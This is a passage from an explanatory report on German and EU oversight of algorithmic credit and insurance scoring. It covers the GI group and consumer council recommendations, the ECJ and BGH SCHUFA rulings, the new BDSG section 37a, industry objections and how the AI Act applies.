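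The health insurers' answers showed that their bonus programmes mostly just added up points. None used a statistical method to link the rewarded activities to better health, so the council considered the fairness of the programmes an urgent question. Car insurers had better data. HUK Coburg told the council that an analysis of its telematics customers had found a clear link between speeding and accidents only when drivers exceeded the limit by more than 30 km/h, a higher threshold than it had previously assumed. Accident records were needed to show that the score's penalty for slight speeding had little basis, because a black-box test could only have revealed that the penalty existed.

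An audit can combine both kinds of evidence. Article 58(1)(b) of the GDPR allows data protection authorities to audit companies, and the council suggests that they could use this power to demand black-box tests or run them themselves. With access to the system, an authority could see scores as well as yes-or-no decisions, compare them with repayment records, and examine the training data and documentation. However, the power exists to enforce data protection law, so it may not cover a score that complies with the GDPR but predicts badly.

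The GI group also recommended certification, which would show the public that a system had met a standard. That standard would first have to be written, because section 31 of the BDSG requires too little to serve as one. The council proposed that companies, authorities and consumer organisations develop quality guidelines from examples of good practice. A certificate can also go out of date, because providers may change their inputs, weights or entire method at any time, and a model's predictions can become less accurate as the economy changes. The test that Schweighofer described, carried out before a system is used, would therefore need to be repeated.

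### Matching oversight to potential harm

Testing every system thoroughly would be expensive. In January 2019 vzbv published an alternative by Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, who wanted the depth of oversight to depend on the harm a system could do to individuals and society. They proposed five classes:

- Class 0: no technical requirements.
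- Class 1: constant monitoring through black-box analysis.
- Class 2: a check of the system's goals as well.
- Class 3: only systems whose decisions people can trace.
- Class 4: no algorithmic decision-making at all.

A shop's system does little damage if it wrongly classifies a customer as liking boldly patterned clothes, since the customer soon notices and can go elsewhere. Krafft and Zweig consider it wasteful to control such a system as strictly as one used in medicine. They contrast it with software designed to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in the way people answered questions. The developers had trained it on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and it wrongly classified the pauses of people less familiar with the language as symptoms.

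Krafft and Zweig share the GI group's confidence in black-box tests but would use them differently. Schweighofer spoke of a check before use and did not say what would count as "sufficient". Krafft and Zweig would continue monitoring class 1 systems during use, and they accept that some uses are too dangerous for any test to justify.

Somebody has to estimate the harm before deciding how closely to look, and that estimate can easily be wrong, as one of Krafft and Zweig's own examples shows. Ryanair's seating software separated 35 per cent of passengers from their group if they did not pay extra to sit together, compared with an average of 18 per cent across airlines. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society, separated families would try to reach each other in an emergency, possibly against the flow of people leaving the aircraft, and slow the evacuation. An official who had classified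 the software by the harm to each passenger would probably have seen only an annoyance and put it in class 0.

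## Who should supervise, and what German policy did with the advice

### An adviser or a regulator

The GI group recommended that the state build up its own expertise on algorithmic decisions. The GI said this would help enforce transparency duties and make testing and auditing effective. A possible "digital agency" would also advise decision-makers in companies, public administration and politics, and inform the public.

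These tasks are advisory, and GI's own summary gives the agency no power to forbid a system or fine its operator. DMEXCO, however, describes the agency as serving "government competence building and regulation", which suggests an authority with such powers.

Krupka thought the biggest challenge would be finding staff, because too few people had the necessary expertise. This is a good argument for a shared agency, since a statistician who can check a credit score for uneven error rates can also check a telematics tariff, whereas regulators hiring separately would compete for the same few specialists. The group also wanted more international research combining computer science and law, with scholarships, doctorates and further expert reports on well-defined questions, and this might eventually have eased the shortage.

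The SVRV was more specific about how the agency should relate to existing regulators. It asked the federal government to examine how a digital agency could support them as a competence centre, perhaps as a federal institute specialising in quality assurance methods. The regulators would keep their powers and get considerably more money for testing scores, as well as better pay for statisticians and computer scientists. The council's model was BaFin, the federal financial supervisor. It also wanted a government task force to draft quality guidelines as soon as the federal Data Ethics Commission had finished its work.

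A competence centre cannot fill a gap in a regulator's mandate. Better statistical advice will not help a data protection authority that has no power to act on an inaccurate score. A central regulator could have a mandate covering all such systems, and consumers would know where to complain. But it would have to learn the law of lending, insurance and employment, which other authorities already know. The council's model also fits better with Krupka's view that many existing laws only need adapting, since regulators already enforce most of those laws.

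### Citation, resemblance and influence

The council's report is the clearest case of somebody using the GI study, which it cites on several points. But the idea for the digital agency was the council's own and dates from 2016.

Krüger, Vogelgesang and Adam (2020) cite the GI study only in passing, and not for its recommendations. In *Verantwortungsbewusste Digitalisierung, gerichtliche Entscheidungen und der Gedanke des fairen Verfahrens*, they ask what the right to a fair trial requires when courts use algorithms. They cite the study on the relationship between consumers and businesses, which they contrast with the state's direct duty to respect fundamental rights, and again on fairness as a technical research field. Two of the GI authors, Borges and Sorge, were professors at Saarland University, where Krüger and Adam worked, so the paper is weak evidence that the study had a wider readership.

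In 2019, the Data Ethics Commission recommended a national competence centre for algorithmic systems to support existing authorities. The recommendation closely resembles the council's proposal, but this does not show that the commission took the idea from the GI group. The group defined its proposed agency less clearly, and the council, which was the group's client, had published the idea first.

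SCHUFA makes the most direct claim of influence. Blasek (2025) reports in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* that its chief executive, Birkholz, said the company's transparency initiative began in 2022 and named the council's 2018 report as an inspiration. That account suits SCHUFA because it dates the initiative to before the company's defeat at the European Court of Justice in 2023. It also credits the council rather than GI. In 2018 SCHUFA had emphasised a different part of the report. According to bank und markt, it pointed to the benefits of credit scoring for society, while the Open Knowledge Foundation quoted the council members who wanted full disclosure.

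Legislators gave other reasons for acting. In a 2024 bill, the government cited its coalition agreement and the European ruling (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024). The *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) gives the reasons for the scoring clause that parliament finally adopted. Its reasons for the clause refer to European case law and new findings about scoring, but mention neither GI nor the council.

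### The courts decide what a decision is

The GI study had found it far from clear what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR. Blasek explains that this uncertainty left people without protection. A bank that refused a loan based on a SCHUFA score could not explain the score, because it had not calculated it. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and therefore owed the applicant only general information.

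The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the problem to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. According to Heuking (2026), the court held that a credit bureau's automated calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for a third party, such as a bank considering a loan. The court also required any national exception to Article 22 to contain safeguards for the people affected. Section 31 of the BDSG, which regulated the calculation, provided few such safeguards.

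The judgment left open when a score is "decisive". The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) objects in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that consumers cannot see how a bank uses a score, and so cannot tell which rights apply. A regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's scores largely guide lenders' behaviour, but the ruling settled only one person's case. The federation wanted the law to presume that a score is decisive unless the company using it shows otherwise.

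On 27 February 2025, the European court ruled in case C-203/22, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company need not disclose its algorithm but must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Trade secrets do not justify refusing all information. Blasek notes that it could be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different data.

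Suppose that paying off one loan would lower an applicant's z in the logistic formula from −2 to −2.4, reducing the default risk from 12 to 8 per cent. The bureau could tell the applicant this without revealing any of the weights. This is a small black-box test on a real person's record. But the bureau chooses which input to vary, so an applicant who hears about the loan may never learn that some other detail mattered more.

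The German Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA in October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man who had received a table of all the scores sent out about him in the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the difference was not explained. According to Pfitzer, the court accepted a refusal close in time to the sending of a score as enough evidence that the score had been decisive. This gives consumers some of what the federation had sought.

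Journalists disagreed about who had won. The headline of Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) announced a decision in favour of the data collectors, while taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reported that SCHUFA had to become more transparent. Both readings have some basis, because the court strengthened the right to an explanation but made it depend on the score endangering a contract. Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026), warned against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA was replacing its old model.

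### The new scoring clause

In May 2024, the Bundestag debated a draft section 37a that would have replaced section 31, but the governing coalition collapsed before the draft could pass. The next coalition added a revised version to a bill on consumer credit. Parliament passed the bill on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), and section 37a took effect on 20 November.

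The new clause permits automated decisions based on probability scores only under certain conditions. It forbids calculating a score from a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or from specially protected data such as health or religion. It also forbids scoring minors. It keeps the old, undemanding requirement that the statistical method be scientifically recognised.

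Whoever calculates the score must disclose, on request, the personal data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential criteria, the scores and who received them. This goes further than the council's joint recommendation of 2018, which exempted trade secrets, but not as far as the full disclosure some members wanted. The text does not require a previous refusal. Unless the courts interpret it as requiring one, the condition in the October rulings will matter much less for new scores.

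The company must also explain how informative the particular score is. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee suggests in its reasons that the company give the Gini coefficient and compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The comparison is close to what the council recommended. The Gini coefficient is a poor choice because it measures how well a model ranks everybody, so it is the same for every person scored. A consumer would learn more from the share of people with a similar score who had defaulted.

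The ban on certain inputs addresses direct discrimination better than indirect discrimination. A bureau may no longer use a customer's age, but it may use the length of their credit history, which is short for most young people. Section 37a does not require anybody to check for unequal error rates like those in the earlier two-group example. It probably does not prevent a bureau from checking either, since the ban concerns calculating the score, and general data protection law still governs other uses of the data.

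A person may contest a decision, state their case and have a human decide. The committee's cost estimate assumes 20,000 challenges a year, each taking 15 minutes to gather data and draft a reply. That may be long enough to correct a mix-up between two people, but it leaves little time to reconsider a borderline refusal.

### The industry's objections

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected to the first draft in its *Stellungnahme zum Änderungsentwurf zur Datenverarbeitung für Scoring-Zwecke* (2024). It argued that the GDPR allowed Germany to add procedural safeguards, such as a right to be heard, but not its own bans on types of data. In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), the credit bureau CRIF also said parts of the draft were contrary to EU law. The committee treats the bans as part of the protection that an exception to Article 22 requires. Only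 the European court can settle this dispute, and a ruling for the industry could remove much of the new clause.

Fraud prevention was the more practical concern. Fraudsters may order goods to large blocks of flats, where they are harder to identify, so retailers want to use the address to estimate the risk. The committee replied that section 37a does not cover automated address matching and other established measures against fraud. This helps a retailer who checks whether an address exists, but less clearly one who calculates a probability of fraud and refuses the order on that basis, because section 37a covers probabilities of future behaviour used to decide on a contract. Bitkom (2026) still objected to the revised version's absolute ban on address and account data.

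The consumer federation shared the council's concern about address data and added that using account data would let every purchase affect a person's chance of getting a contract. These arguments are weaker against a narrow fraud check than against a credit score.

Bitkom also thought the clause could reach almost every sector, although the government expected it to affect only about a dozen companies. The committee kept the broad wording and the low estimate, but it did give way on the underlying data. The first draft would have barred companies from using that data for any other purpose, which Bitkom called unworkable. The final version restricts only the resulting score.

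In parliament the AfD, which voted against the bill, argued that worse scores would lead to loans for people who could not afford them. According to the GI study, removing inputs does usually reduce accuracy. The AfD also argued that consumers would consent to the use of banned data to get better terms, and section 37a does leave the GDPR's separate exception for consent in place. The Greens welcomed the new clause as overdue, though they rejected the bill as a whole.

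### SCHUFA's score and the AI Act

SCHUFA had begun to change its product before the clause took effect. Blasek counts more than 250 criteria behind its six older industry scores. The new score uses 12 and excludes age and address. Consumers can see how many points they get for each criterion, but not necessarily why. Blasek asks why the timing of three new accounts or credit cards should decide whether someone gets 82 points or none, and whether people are moving from one black box to the next. The score may also discourage consumers from switching banks.

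Neither section 37a nor the new score creates the duty to test that the GI group wanted. The nearest counterpart is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. For credit scoring, providers carry out this conformity assessment themselves, which is weaker than certification by an independent body.

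These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026) reports that the EU then postponed parts of the act through its "Digital Omnibus". During the negotiations, the member states and the European Parliament supported 2 December 2027 as the new date for this kind of high-risk system.

The duties may not apply to SCHUFA's score at all. Birkholz said the company was avoiding complex AI models because they are harder to explain. Blasek doubts that a tool that merely adds up points is an AI system, though choosing the 12 criteria might involve one. In autumn 2025 there was still no official assessment. If Blasek is right, a bureau may avoid the duty to test its score by making it simple enough to explain, even though a simple score can also be inaccurate or unfair.

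Germany made the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy and telecommunications networks, the central regulator for the AI Act. Under an implementing law in force since 29 July 2026, it monitors the market and handles complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Michael Schäfer writes in *Bundesnetzagentur* that it must also promote innovation, which could conflict with strict supervision. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, which may gain business from more testing, welcomed the concentration of powers and called for capable supervisors to be in place quickly.

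Supervision of credit scoring is still divided. By default, the AI Act makes the financial supervisor, which in Germany is BaFin, responsible for AI systems that regulated financial institutions use in their financial services. BaFin would therefore normally supervise a bank's own scoring model, while the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise an AI system at a credit bureau. Data protection authorities enforce section 37a against both banks and credit bureaus. The government's bill for the implementing law also provided for a competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to support other authorities, which is the closest Germany has come to the proposed digital agency.

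### The recommendations and the law in December 2026

The table compares the main proposals with the law. The first five come from the GI group and the other four from the council, though both called for a digital agency.

| Recommendation | Counterpart | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before use | In part | AI Act duties, postponed and limited to AI systems |
| Legal right to carry out tests | None | People can request explanations but cannot submit test cases |
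| Certification | In part | The provider's own conformity assessment under the AI Act |
| Public expertise and a digital agency | In part | The Bundesnetzagentur, mainly as a regulator for AI |
| Research across law and computer science | None | No research programme in the scoring clause or the AI Act's duties |
| Disclosure of important features and weights | Yes | Section 37a |
| Disclosure of how scores differ between protected groups | None | Only a suggested comparison with other parts of the population |
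| Quality measures reported to supervisors | In part | AI Act documentation, with the same limits as testing |
| Lawsuits by associations over discrimination | In part | Injunctions against breaches of section 37a |

The last entry is based on an amendment in which Parliament added section 37a to the list of consumer protection laws that associations can enforce through injunctions. A consumer organisation can therefore sue a bureau that uses people's age, but the amendment does not let it challenge a score that disadvantages older people without using a banned input. In committee, the Left party called for broader rights for associations and better-equipped supervisors, but the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted down its motion.

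Krupka's view that existing laws might only need adapting has held up fairly well for transparency. The European court derived much of the right to an explanation from the GDPR as it stood in 2018, and the German parliament replaced one clause of the BDSG. Testing, however, required a new EU regulation, whose main duties for credit scoring do not yet apply.
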